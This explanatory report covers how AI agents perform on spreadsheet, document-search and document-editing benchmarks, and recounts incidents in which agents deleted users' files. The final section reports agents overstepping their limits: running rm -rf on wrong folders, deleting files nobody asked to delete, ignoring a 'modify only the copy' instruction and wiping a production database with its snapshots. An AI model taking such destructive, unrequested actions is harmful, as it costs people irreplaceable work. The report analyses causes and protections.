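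A formula can also be wrong and still give the right answer. In another task, Claude had to add up the last four quarters of EBITDA, a measure of operating profit. Its formula was off by one quarter, but the quarterly figures were so similar that the total matched the expected answer. If a company earned 10, 11, 9, 10 and 10 million dollars in five quarters, for example, the first four add up to 40 million, and so do the last four. If it earns 14 million in the sixth quarter, the correct total rises to 43 million, while a formula that lags by a quarter still gives 40 million.

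Comparing the results of several models would not catch every mistake either. One of the easiest tasks concerned money that customers owed a company. All four agents that worked properly in the simple harness accounted for an increase in this money but missed the decrease that offset it. They all reported second-year cash of 1,275 instead of the correct 1,375.

Failures on harder tasks were often easier to see. ChatGPT's Excel add-in built a working model for one competition task and created a sheet for the answers, but left it empty. Claude's add-in frequently left parts of hard tasks unfinished.

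### Why the two tests disagree

Claude Code running Fable 5 scored 92.4 on the easy tasks in MBABench. In July, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI reported in *Kimi K3* (2026) that the same model and harness scored 34.7% on SpreadsheetBench 2, so most of the difference must come from the tests.

The biggest reason is how each test scores a partly correct workbook. Suppose an agent builds a clear, well-organized model but gets one final figure wrong. MBABench would fail it on one or more accuracy criteria and give it credit for the rest, while SpreadsheetBench 2 would give it nothing. A workbook with correct numbers pasted in and no formulas could pass SpreadsheetBench 2, which compares the values that cells display, but MBABench would mark it down for hard-coding.

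The tasks also differ, because an agent building a new workbook can choose the layout, while one repairing an existing workbook has to work out someone else's. The agents failed on the bank and Procter & Gamble models because they didn't work out the layout well enough. Much office work starts from an existing workbook, since people usually have last month's file and want it updated.

Grading by exact match can be unfair when several answers are acceptable, a limitation that *SpreadsheetBench 2* acknowledges. To reduce the problem, its creators had two finance professionals solve each task independently, without seeing the reference answer, then repaired 96 of the tasks they kept and dropped about 80 others. Some tasks may still be ambiguous, as the two definitions of debt suggest.

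This might help explain why the top scores have stopped rising. Moonshot reports 34.8% for its own model, Kimi K3, 32.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. None of these beats the 34.89% that Opus 4.6 scored in March in a different harness. Yet in MBABench, agents built on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol clearly outperformed one built on Opus 4.6. Either the newer models are no better at restoring somebody else's workbook, or a growing share of their failures comes from the harness and the strict matching, and the overall scores don't show which.

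### Several tasks on messy files

Exact matching cannot be the only reason for low scores, because agents also score low on *Finch*, which does not require it. Its human graders accepted different layouts or formulas as long as the agent followed the instructions without critical errors or unintended changes. GPT-5.1 Pro passed only 38.4% of 172 workflows, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 25.0%. Both models date from 2025, so current agents should do better.

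Finch resembles office work more closely than the other tests in that most of its workflows combine several tasks on the same files, such as importing data from a PDF, finding related figures in another workbook, and calculating a total. The agent passes a workflow only if it completes every task.

| Tasks in the workflow | Workflows | Passed by GPT-5.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | 48.6% |
| 2 | 84 | 42.4% |
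| 3 | 33 | 33.3% |
| 4 or more | 18 | 5.6% |

The success rate falls gradually as workflows grow to three tasks. If each task had an independent 48.6% chance of success, only about 24% of two-task workflows and 11% of three-task workflows would pass. The actual figures are much higher, probably because an agent that understands the files well enough for one task is more likely to manage the next. The sharp drop at four tasks is less informative because it reflects only 18 attempts, one of which succeeded. Most of these workflows also involved searching the web, so length may have been only part of the problem.

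The researchers also looked for the first clear error in each of Sonnet 4.5's failed workflows. In 35% of cases, the agent misunderstood an existing formula or wrote a wrong one. In 25%, it took data from the wrong place, and in another 25%, its code was invalid or did not fit the sheet's layout. It misunderstood the task in 10% and produced faulty formatting, charts or reports in the remaining 5%. Because the researchers stopped at the first error, these shares probably understate problems that arise late in the work, such as formatting.

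### Shorter jobs and newer agents

Agents do much better when the job is small and self-contained. The original SpreadsheetBench, by Ma, Zhang and colleagues, has 912 questions that people asked on Excel forums. In one, the user needs to extract part of the text in each cell of a column. Sigurðarson (2026), in *An agent with a spreadsheet engine beats one without*, reports that an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 scored 91.25% on 400 of these questions. His company makes the agent, but the result also appears on the benchmark's official leaderboard. People can therefore expect far fewer failures when they ask for one formula at a time than when they give the agent a workbook with a dozen linked sheets.

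Agents can also build simple models well. *Claude for Excel is Transformative for Basic Spreadsheet Modeling and Analysis* (2026) gave Claude five basic problems for which the researchers already had models they trusted. Claude produced each spreadsheet within a few minutes. The researchers compared its results with their own, then changed some of the inputs and compared again, which is a good way to expose hard-coded values. They judged all five models correct. But Claude had also changed one of the data values it was given, and a wrong input can produce wrong results even when the formulas are correct. Five problems are too few to estimate how often this happens.

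The most recent detailed comparison is *MBABench-2.0* (October 2026). Claude Fable 5.1, running in Claude Code and Cowork, was narrowly the most accurate model. In one of its workbooks, every input had a reference to its source in the original file or the instructions, and every judgment had a named owner and a date. These references make it easier for a colleague to trace a figure.

Fable 5.1 was also the most likely to compare its results with outside benchmarks, but it sometimes derived the acceptable range from the workbook's own inputs. If a rent figure in the workbook is wrong, a range based on it may be wrong in the same way, so the check will pass. It helps to find out where the range comes from before relying on it.

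### How often people make mistakes

People make many mistakes in spreadsheets too. Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii spent decades collecting research on these errors. His review *What We Know About Spreadsheet Errors*, revised in 2008, reports that audits since 1995 had found errors in 88% of the spreadsheets audited. He concluded that even careful developers leave errors in 1% or more of formula cells.

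Claude Opus 4.6 left errors in about 67% of the workbooks in SpreadsheetBench 2, a lower rate than auditors found in people's spreadsheets, but the two rates aren't directly comparable. The auditors examined complete spreadsheets that organizations had built themselves, whereas Claude did only part of the work, starting from professionally prepared workbooks and detailed instructions.

Comparing cells has the opposite problem. Opus 4.6 got about 8% of template cells wrong, compared with Panko's 1%, but the two rates are based on different ways of counting errors. An audit normally counts a mistake once, in the cell where someone made it, while SpreadsheetBench 2 counts every required cell with a wrong value, including those that are wrong only because they depend on another cell. One wrong growth rate could therefore count as one error in an audit and ten in the benchmark.

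Panko's rate does show how hard it is to produce a perfect workbook. Someone who made independent errors in 1% of cells would complete a 66-cell template without a mistake about 52% of the time, since 0.99⁶⁶ ≈ 0.52. Opus 4.6's rate was almost the same, at 52.58%. The match is partly a coincidence, because people's errors cluster too and templates differ in size. A fair comparison would give people and agents the same workbooks and grade both by the same rules. Professionals did solve the tasks in SpreadsheetBench 2 to check them, but the benchmark gives no score for their work.

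## How well do agents read and edit documents?

Tests have given conflicting results on whether agents or people are more accurate at finding facts in large collections of documents, though agents can be many times faster. Changing a document is riskier, because an agent can make the requested edit but damage something else. This damage accumulates when a model edits the same document repeatedly.

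### People and agents on the same questions

Some tests of document search give people and agents the same tasks and grade both by the same rules. *OfficeQA Pro* (Opsahl-Ong, Singhvi and colleagues, 2026) uses questions about the US Treasury Bulletin, a financial publication. The archive goes back to 1939 and has 89,000 pages, and the issues from before 1996 are scans of paper copies.

One question is about US defense spending in 1940 and 1953. To answer it, a person or agent has to find the monthly figures for both years, add them up, look up a price index online to adjust for inflation, and calculate the difference. The grading is so strict that if the right answer is 543 million, 543.1 million is marked wrong.

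Three people who had helped create the test tried 30 randomly chosen questions, none of which they had written or reviewed. The agents were Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's agent software, GPT-5.4 in Codex, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in Google's Gemini CLI. Each result below is an average across the three people or the three agents.

| Material to search | People, PDFs | Agents, PDFs | Agents, PDFs converted to text |
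|---|---|---|---|
| The whole archive | 34.6% correct, 31.4 minutes | 50.0% correct, 15.4 minutes | 56.7% correct, 3.5 minutes |
| Only the pages needed | 51.1% correct, 19.2 minutes | 71.1% correct, 5.3 minutes | 72.2% correct, 2.1 minutes |

People got about half the questions wrong even when they had the right pages. Their most common error was picking a similar figure, such as total public debt instead of total interest-bearing public debt. They also gave answers in the wrong units or mistyped them, such as writing 0.8525 instead of 0.88525. The agents never mistyped numbers, because their code carried them from one step to the next. The strict grading probably makes people look worse than they would in an office, where a colleague might accept an answer in trillions instead of millions.

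*AGORA* (2026) got the opposite result. On 40 questions about collections of workplace documents, graduate researchers answered 82.5% correctly, while the strongest model answered 60.0%. The researchers worked in a text editor with the same search tool as the agents, whereas the people in OfficeQA Pro browsed PDFs on a website with only basic keyword search. The AGORA researchers' better tools may explain much of the difference between the two studies, although the questions also differed.

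People also make mistakes when reading only one file. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, human annotators scored 78.6% on questions about Word documents, 68.3% on PowerPoint files and 45.9% on Excel files. Only one person answered each question, so the figures do not show how much scores vary between people.

### Converting the PDFs first

The main test in OfficeQA Pro has 133 questions. They are harder than an ordinary mix because Opsahl-Ong and colleagues excluded every question that two earlier agents had both answered correctly. Converting the PDFs to structured text beforehand made all three agents more accurate and much faster on these questions.

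| Agent | Original PDFs | Converted text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1%, 31.2 minutes, $4.55 per question | 54.1%, 5.3 minutes, $5.93 per question |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.1%, 13.1 minutes, $1.79 per question | 56.4%, 3.6 minutes, $1.26 per question |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.1%, 26.4 minutes, $6.21 per question | 29.3%, 2.9 minutes, $1.61 per question |

The agents all used software to extract text from PDFs instead of using the model's ability to read images of pages. The software sometimes misread digits or shifted the columns of a table. The agents also had to repeat the extraction for each question, whereas someone who converts an archive in advance does it only once.

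The researchers work at Databricks, which sells the converter they used. In an agent they built themselves, average accuracy was 50.4% with the Databricks converter, 38.4% with Docling and 31.1% with unstructured.io. An independent comparison might rank the converters differently, but such large gaps suggest that the choice of converter matters.

The benefit may be smaller for ordinary office files. Many PDFs contain a hidden layer of text that software can read directly, and the researchers removed this layer from the bulletins to make the test fairer. Recent digital contracts would normally still have it, so the agent would have less to extract and fewer chances to misread a number.

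Claude Opus 4.6 still got a third of the questions wrong when it received only the pages it needed, already converted to text. Most of the remaining errors across agents came from rounding too early or using the wrong formula for harder statistical questions.

Agents searching the whole archive also used outdated figures. The Treasury often revises a number in a later issue. For example, the December 2013 issue changed figures for March, May and June that had appeared in September. Agents frequently stopped at the first plausible number, even when the instructions told them to find the most recent one. In the bike-share example, by contrast, the agent would not have known that a corrected file replaced the original.

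### An office proficiency exam

Agents also have to produce files. *Mind the Gap* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the practical part of China's National Computer Rank Examination, which certifies people's office skills. In one of the 200 tasks, the agent has to turn a plain Word document into a brochure with a header image, heading styles, three columns and mailing labels.

Each task is worth 100 points, spread over dozens of small details that a program checks. For instance, setting one phrase in the right font might earn 0.8 points. An agent that does 70% of a task correctly gets about 70 points, so these scores don't measure how often agents get a whole document right.

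Lv and colleagues first had each model write its code in a single attempt, without running it. They then tested two coding agents, which had up to an hour per task to run and correct their code.

| System | Word | Excel | PowerPoint | Overall score | Code ran without crashing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, one attempt | 30.2 | 55.9 | 23.2 | 36.2 | 56.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one attempt | 41.6 | 44.9 | 24.0 | 36.6 | 61.5% |
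| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.3 | 66.3 | 50.7 | 53.0 | 98.0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 57.4 | 82.2 | 67.0 | 68.8 | 99.0% |

The coding agents almost eliminated crashes. Besides retrying, they could control the real Office programs through a Windows interface called COM. This gave them features that the usual Python libraries lack, which helped especially with PowerPoint animations.

Codex scored 68.8 on the practical part of the exam. This isn't a pass, because the 60-point pass mark applies to the full exam, which also includes multiple-choice questions. Solutions that candidates had shared online averaged 95.5, but they are a poor measure of ordinary ability, since people are more likely to share answers they are confident about.

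The instructions were in Chinese, but that does not seem to explain the best models' low scores. When the researchers translated the tasks into English, GPT-5.5's score with one attempt rose from 36.2 to 40.0, while Claude Opus 4.7's fell from 36.6 to 34.7.

### Correct operations, wrong details

When Codex lost points, it had usually identified what to do but got the exact setting wrong. Lv and colleagues attributed 97.4% of the lost points, excluding crashes, to this kind of error. They based the labels mainly on the grading program's error reports, so the share is approximate and may be too high.

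Some of these details are easy for a person but hard for an agent. A person can choose a footer called "Blank (Three Columns)" from a gallery in two or three clicks, while an agent that works in code has to use its internal name or rebuild it from scratch. In one Word task, Claude Opus 4.7 built its own version of the footer and lost the points. In an Excel task, all its formulas were correct, but it lost 13 points because the chart settings were wrong.

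How much it matters that an agent imitates formatting by hand depends on how the document will be used. A footer made without Word's footer feature may look fine on a printed page. But if an agent makes a line look like a heading by enlarging the text, without applying Word's heading style, an automatic table of contents will normally leave it out. The fault may not appear until a colleague updates the contents page.

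### Repairs that make the file worse

Trying again can also undo correct work. On 23 of the 200 tasks (11.5%), Codex scored lower than the same model did in a single attempt. In some of these tasks, Codex had damaged a working document through successive changes.

Some of the 23 cases may have other causes. The model making a single attempt received screenshots and a prepared version of the instructions, while Codex received only the raw exam paper and the files. Codex may have done worse on some tasks because it had less information, or by chance.

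*When Jev Helps and Hurts* (2026) found a similar problem with newer models. In one experiment, a separate system called Jev decided whether an agent's work on a spreadsheet task needed revision. This raised the success rate of GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, from 60.0% to 66.4%. But it lowered the rate of the much stronger GPT-6.1 Sol from 87.9% to 81.1%, and four other models also did worse. In one of Sol's tasks, Jev rejected a workbook with cells that Sol had deliberately left blank.

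A request to revise is more likely to fix a mistake in a weak model's work than in a strong model's, because the weak model makes more of them. A mistaken objection can also lead a strong model to change a good answer. When someone thinks a document is nearly finished, it is therefore safer to name the specific fault and keep a copy of the current version, because a general request to improve the document can lead the model to change parts that were already correct.

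### An edit and its reverse

Testing an agent on a single task also reveals little about how well it maintains a document it updates every week. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), Microsoft researchers Laban, Schnabel and Neville tested what happens to a document after many edits. Their test, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 kinds of professional document, including accounting ledgers, recipes, subtitles and sheet music.

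To grade an edit, researchers would normally need a correct version of the edited document, which is expensive to prepare. DELEGATE-52 avoids this by pairing every edit with its reverse. One example starts with the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a nonprofit organization:

1. The model splits the ledger into separate files, one for each category of expense.
2. In a new session, the model merges those files back into one ledger in date order.
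3. A program compares the merged ledger with the original.

If every entry has survived, the two ledgers match. Steps 1 and 2 make up one round trip. The model then makes another edit to the merged ledger, such as converting the amounts to euros, and reverses it. The full test has ten round trips, or 20 interactions. The model never gets the original back, so any damage from one round trip stays in the document for the next.

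The comparison uses a similarity score designed for each kind of document. A program breaks the text into parts and compares them one by one. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each make up 40% of the score, and the tips make up 20%. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score considerably, although only one character is different. Writing 0.2 kilograms instead of 200 grams, or listing the ingredients in another order, does not affect the score.

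In the paper's notation, the score after k interactions is RS@k = sim(s, ŝ), where s is the original document, ŝ is the document after k/2 round trips, and sim is the similarity function. A score of 100 means all the measured content survived.

This method measures whether the content survives, but not whether the edit was right. For example, if the model files a hotel bill under meals, merging the files returns the bill to the ledger, and the score doesn't reflect the mistake. A model that ignored both instructions would also score 100, so Laban and colleagues checked that the models were attempting the edits.

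### What was left after 20 interactions

The three best models lost an average of about 25% of the content, and the average loss across all 19 models tested was about 50%. The last column below shows how often a model had at least one *critical failure*, a round trip that lowered the score by ten points or more.

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a critical failure |
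|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96.4% |

Individual documents degrade less steadily than these averages can suggest. The models usually preserved nearly everything for several rounds, then lost a lot in a single round. Critical failures account for 86.1% of the total damage for Claude Opus 4.6, although about half its runs had none. Someone who finds the first few edits perfect could easily stop checking just before a serious failure.

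When models damaged documents, weaker ones mostly deleted content, while stronger ones mostly altered it, which is harder to notice. For example, counting the entries in a ledger would reveal a missing payment, but not a payment with the wrong amount.

Python code was the main exception, with 17 of the 19 models preserving it almost without loss. Laban and colleagues call a model "ready" for a kind of document if it scores at least 98 after 20 interactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached this level for 11 of the 52 kinds, and Python was the only kind for which most models did. Models generally do best in fields like programming, where automatic tests can show during training whether an answer is right. Someone who has seen a model edit code well therefore has little reason to assume it will edit an earnings statement as reliably.

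### Why the later rounds did less damage

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 94.2 after the first round trip and 73.1 after the tenth. Each of the last nine round trips preserved about 97.2% of the remaining score on average. If every round trip had done as much damage as the first, the final score would have been about 55 (0.942¹⁰ ≈ 0.55).

Part of the reason may be that later rounds often repeated earlier edits, since each document came with only five to ten. Documents also differ in difficulty. If a document is still intact after several rounds, it is probably easy for the model and likely to stay intact in the next. An already badly damaged document has less left to damage.

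In a longer test with the same edits, the damage continued more slowly, and GPT-5.4's score fell from 72.9 after 20 interactions to 58.7 after 100.

A model's score after the first round is also a poor predictor of its later scores. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two interactions, at 91.5 and 91.1, but after 20, GPT-5 had fallen to 48.3 and Kimi K2.5 to 64.1.

### Long documents and unrelated files

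Longer documents degraded more. GPT-5.4's final score was 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 English words), but 59.9 on those of about 10,000 tokens. After the first round trip, the scores were much closer, at 97.3 and 90.1.

Unneeded files also made the damage worse. The default setup included documents on the same subject that the task did not require, such as Hack Club's expense policy. Without them, GPT-5.4's final score rose from 71.5 to 77.8, though its score after two interactions barely changed. This is a good reason to give an agent only the files a job requires.

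In tests, GPT-5.2 also did worse on edits that reorganized the whole document, such as splitting, merging or classifying its contents, than on local changes to the text. Splitting the ledger by category involves all of these, so it is harder than correcting a supplier's name.

Images fared far worse than text. In a small additional experiment with nine image models, none scored above 65 after the first round trip, and the best final score was 30.4. An agent that uses an image model to change one date on a company's poster could therefore easily alter the rest of it.

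### Would a real coding agent do better?

The main results come from models working without tools. These models received the documents as text and wrote out the whole edited version, so any line could change. A coding agent can instead edit one passage and leave the rest of the file alone.

Laban and colleagues tested four GPT models with tools for reading files, writing files and running code. All four scored lower with the tools than without them, by about six points on average. GPT-5.2 fell the least, from 66.1 to 63.4, and GPT-5.4 fell from 71.5 to 68.3. With the tools, the models processed two to five times as much text, and they still often wrote out whole files. GPT-5.4 ran code for 45% of its edits and GPT-4.1 for only 10%.

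Willison objected to this experiment in the Hacker News discussion *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, arguing that reading a whole file and writing it out again is much the same as working without tools. Modern coding agents have commands that replace or insert a particular piece of text, which the researchers' harness lacked. Willison acknowledged that the models could have written Python code to do the same thing, but nothing in the instructions encouraged them to. He was confident that an experienced engineer could raise the scores by improving the harness.

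His argument is strongest for small edits. If an agent changes the notice period in a contract with a replace command, it cannot reword the payment terms, because it never retypes them. The command helps less when the agent splits a ledger, since every entry has to move. The model could instead assign each entry a category, and a script could then copy the entries into the matching files. The amounts would stay intact, though the model could still put an entry in the wrong category.

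In *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Microsoft agrees that the harness was simplified and does not represent the systems that companies use. It describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test and says products can reduce the damage with verification loops and specialized tools, but it doesn't give figures for the reduction. Neither the reply nor the Hacker News discussion includes a rerun with Claude Code or Codex.

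The choice of tasks also put coding agents at a disadvantage. Laban and colleagues left out anything a short program could easily do, such as sorting a spreadsheet, because they did not consider it representative of what people delegate. But people do give agents jobs like this, such as merging the twelve bike-share files. The results provide little evidence about how well agents do such work, where the ability to write code helps them most.

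The models in the test are also out of date. Scores rose from 14.7 for GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released 16 months later, so the latest models probably preserve documents better. How much better is hard to say, because tests of document editing often use older models. For example, *WordInferBench* (2026), a Word editing test published in November, ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5.

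Full coding agents still make many mistakes with documents. In July, *DocOps* (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex on document tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code passed 55.2% of them. This isn't directly comparable to the same model's final score of 66.0 in DELEGATE-52, which measures how much of the document stayed intact, because DocOps measures whether the agent completed the task. DocOps also found that agents struggled mainly to keep track of the document, and of how one step depended on another, over a long series of changes, rather than to make individual edits.

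## Why do agents delete the wrong files?

In most of the reported cases, the agent ran a working delete command on the wrong folder. It had mistaken a folder of someone's work for a temporary folder, an empty one or a test copy. Often the person had not asked it to delete anything. How much they permanently lost depended mainly on which files the agent could access and whether there were other copies it couldn't access.

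### A syllabus and a year of lecture notes

In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes, then went to lunch. The next day he wrote on X, "Claude deleted a year of con law lecture notes and my current syllabus" (quoted in PC Format's *Masz prawo być zły*, 2026).

Baude also posted a screenshot of Claude's message, which Sina's *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026) describes in detail. Claude had deleted the final syllabus for fall 2026 and all the 2023 class notes in the top-level folder. It had found one wrong page reference but had not made the edits Baude asked for. Claude admitted the deletion before Baude noticed it, and asked whether he could restore the files through Dropbox or wanted Claude to try. Baude recovered everything through Dropbox and shared the story as a warning.

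It is still unclear why Claude deleted Baude's files. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) points out that the public does not know which Claude model he used, or which product gave it access to his files. Claude may have misread the request, its software may have had a fault, or its permissions may have been too broad. The screenshot lists the missing files, but only a record of the commands could show why Claude deleted them.

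Updating page numbers does not require deleting anything. Claude may have made converted copies of the old Word files to search, then deleted the originals along with the copies. That would fit the loss of files from a single folder level, but this is only a guess.

### A backup, a test and a copy

Three reports from August and September 2026 give more detail about how agents come to delete the wrong files, though each depends mainly on the account of the person who lost the files.

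Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that an anonymous Reddit user asked Claude to back up a Windows computer. Claude concluded that it had put the backup in the wrong place, then deleted the user's profile folder, which it mistook for the misplaced copy. That folder normally holds documents, desktop files and settings.

Claude probably deleted the user's files because it misread a path during a clean-up nobody had asked for. The Windows folder `C:\Users\` is written as `/c/Users/` in the Unix-style program where Claude was typing commands. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude seems to have expected the first form and mistaken the second for a temporary backup. The reported command, `rm -rf "/c/Users/harih/"`, covers only one person's profile, although the user said that Claude had wiped the "entire drive".

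The second case began with a request for a tool to delete files safely. Sebastien Guillemot, a developer, was annoyed that agents left junk in his computer's folder for temporary files. He asked Claude Fable for a script that would give each agent its own temporary folder and empty it when the agent finished. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes what happened next:

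1. Fable suggested having the script detect which agents were still running, so that it would not delete files in use. Guillemot found the resulting code far too complicated.
2. Fable started a second copy of itself to look for faults in the script.
3. Anthropic's harness judged the script risky and switched to an older model, first Claude Opus 5 and then Claude Opus 4.8.
4. Opus 4.8 ran the safety test, and Guillemot lost 700 GB of data, including a week's work.

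Tom's Hardware attributes the loss to a variable collision. A variable in a script is a name that stands for a value, such as a folder's path. If a script uses the same name for two folders, the second path replaces the first, and a command meant to delete a temporary folder can delete the other one instead.

Guillemot is a named developer, so his account is easier to follow up than an anonymous post. The claim that changing models contributed to the deletion is weaker. The switch came shortly before the deletion, but only a rerun with Fable could suggest whether that model would have avoided the mistake. With any model, the test should have used a folder of dummy files or only listed the files it would delete.

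The third case is the least certain because nobody has independently verified it. *I broke something* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported a Reddit user's claim that Claude Code had deleted about 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Cross gives the time as 103 seconds and adds that the developer had told Claude, "Only modify the copy, don't touch the original."

Cross attributes the deletion to a Windows directory junction, a link that looks like an ordinary folder but leads to a folder somewhere else. If the "data" folder in a test copy is a junction to the original project's data, the files in it appear to belong to the copy but are actually the originals. Some delete commands remove only the link, while others follow it and delete the original files. Claude could therefore have tried to obey the instruction and still deleted the originals.

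### Why one wrong path costs so much

A person who deletes a folder with the mouse usually sends it to the recycle bin and can restore it. Agents generally delete files with typed commands or scripts, which often bypass the bin. Several of these reports involve the command `rm -rf`, where *r* means "include everything inside this folder" and *f* means "don't ask for confirmation".

A very small slip in a delete command can erase the wrong files. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's explanation of how Claude Code erased most of a user's Mac with the command `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three items are project folders, but `~/` is shorthand for the user's entire home directory.

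The same command, `rm -rf`, also destroyed a family's photographs. Futurism reports that Nick Davidov had asked Claude Cowork to organize his wife's desktop. Claude's script ran the command on the existing photo folder, which held nearly two decades of pictures, because Claude had mistaken it for a separate, empty folder. The `rmdir` command, which removes a folder only if it is empty, would have stopped with an error and left the photographs intact.

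Deletion also happens too fast for anyone to intervene. If the Reddit user's figures are right, Claude Code deleted about 466 files a second. Someone watching the screen might have needed ten seconds to understand what was happening, and by then Claude Code would have deleted more than 4,600 files.

Deletions are harder to undo than many other mistakes. When Cowork used the wrong date filter on Willison's blog drafts, the command only listed files, so he could have asked again. A wrong formula in a budget can be expensive, but the data it should have used are usually still there. After a deletion, the user may be unable to recover the files, even if they notice immediately.

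### Why the reports give no rate

News reports cannot show how often agents delete the wrong files, because they don't include the number of sessions in which agents deleted files or the number in which they deleted something the user wanted to keep.

Even very rare failures would produce regular stories. Codex had more than 5 million weekly users in June. If each had started just one session a week, and one session in a million had caused a serious deletion, there would have been about five cases a week. But many deletions probably never reach the news. A user who restores a file in two minutes has little reason to post about it, and may not even notice the loss of one old document out of thousands.

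Incident databases have the same limitation. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) records one case in a public monitor of AI incidents, but such entries include only cases that somebody noticed. These stories all involve Claude models, but they don't show that Claude deletes more files than other agents. More people may use Claude for this kind of work, or journalists may be more likely to choose stories about it.

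Company records would be better evidence, because Anthropic and OpenAI could count how often users stop a deletion, restore files afterwards or complain about losing them.

### Which protections would have helped?

The table applies five protections to Baude's case and the three from August and September, assuming that the reported mechanisms are correct.

| Protection | Baude's files | Profile folder | 700 GB of data | 48,000 files |
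|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing one folder | The syllabus, if it was elsewhere | Yes | Yes | Only if the limit also applied to links |
| Working on a copy | Yes, if Claude could not reach the originals | No | No | No, the developer had made one |
| Sandbox | Only files he had not shared | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it contained only the copy |
| Blocking deletion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Version history or a backup out of reach | Yes, he recovered everything | Everything up to the last backup | Everything up to the last backup | Everything up to the last backup |

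The first four protections prevent a loss, and the last one repairs it. The "Yes" for blocking deletion applies only if the block covers every way the agent can delete a file, which is hard to achieve.

Sharing only one folder with an agent keeps it from deleting files elsewhere on the computer. The software has to enforce this limit, because an agent can misunderstand an instruction to stay in a folder. The limit works best when the folder contains little besides the files the task needs. Baude's syllabus would have been safe in a folder he had not shared, but he may have wanted Claude to update the 2023 notes, and Claude would have needed access to them to do that.

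Some jobs need wider access. A backup program has to read everything it copies, but it does not need permission to change the originals. If Claude had been given only read access to the profile folder and write access to an empty external drive, its attempt to delete the profile would have failed.

In the Mac Power Users forum thread *Claude deleting entire company database*, one user describes telling staff to copy files to a separate folder before an AI system works on them. The same user let Cowork work on a book project only in a duplicate folder. This is a good habit for office work, since copying a folder of documents usually takes a few seconds.

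But a copy protects the originals only if the agent can't reach them. The Reddit user had a test copy and a clear instruction, and lost the project anyway. It is safer to put the copy in its own folder, share only that folder, and check that it contains no links to other folders. When the agent finishes, a person can compare the result with the original before replacing anything. This comparison also protects against damage within a file, such as the altered ledger entries in DELEGATE-52.

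If Opus 4.8 had tested Guillemot's script in a sandbox of dummy files, the variable collision would have deleted those instead. Real files in a shared folder would still be exposed, and Dartmouth's *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices* advises keeping financial records, passwords and personal data out of such folders.

Because Cowork's sandbox is on Anthropic's servers, a stray command there should not be able to empty a user's home directory. But Claude can also control the user's screen. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* states that Claude can then open, change or delete files outside the connected folders through the apps a user approves.

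### Blocking deletion

When Anthropic released Cowork in January 2026, it said that Claude would delete a file only if instructed to, ITPro reports. It also warned that Claude might misinterpret instructions, and advised people to limit it to one folder and keep separate backups. The assurance about deletion did not hold in Davidov's case, where he asked Claude to organize a desktop and Claude chose to delete files as a step in doing so.

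Cowork's current rule is stricter and requires Claude to ask before permanently deleting a file. If Baude had been using Cowork and this protection had worked, Claude should have had to wait until he came back from lunch. Davidov would also have had a chance to refuse, though a prompt that described the photo folder as empty might have misled him too. People also may not read such prompts carefully.

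Anthropic says the rule does not cover computer use, when Claude clicks and types on the user's screen. It also describes the prompt only for permanent deletion, so the prompt may not appear when Claude saves a faulty version over a good one, which can also lose a user's work.

Files in online services have separate controls. If a connector lists deletion as its own tool, a user can set that tool to "Blocked", and Cowork will not use it in any permission mode. Blocking gives stronger protection than automatic approval, where a safety check reviews risky actions but Anthropic acknowledges it can miss some. Many people who want a report from their cloud storage never need the agent to delete anything there, so they lose nothing by blocking deletion.

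Blocking deletion on a computer is harder, because an agent can delete a file in many ways. If the harness forbids the `rm` command, a Python script can still remove the file or replace its contents. Cross therefore recommends using file system permissions to let the agent write only to the files the task requires. The operating system will then block changes to any other file, whichever command the agent tries.

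### Backups the agent cannot reach

Baude got his files back because Dropbox had kept earlier versions of them. A synchronized copy would not have been enough, because when someone deletes a file on one computer, a synchronization service normally deletes it from the others too. These services usually keep deleted files and old versions for a limited time, so a person who discovers a missing file months later may not be able to recover it.

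A backup offers little protection if the agent can delete it. In the Reddit user's project, Claude Code reportedly wiped the local history kept by Git, which many programmers use to save versions of their work. Git normally stores this history in a hidden folder inside the project, so deleting the project also deletes the history. A copy on a service such as GitHub would have survived, as long as Claude could not delete it.

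Companies have made the same mistake with much larger systems. Alexey Grigorev, who runs the course site DataTalks.Club, wanted to move another website onto the infrastructure that site used. Claude advised against this, but he went ahead. Claude Code then wiped 2.5 years of records and the snapshots, or saved copies, meant for recovering them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots*. It used Terraform, a tool that can create or remove a whole set of servers and databases with one command, according to the OECD's entry.

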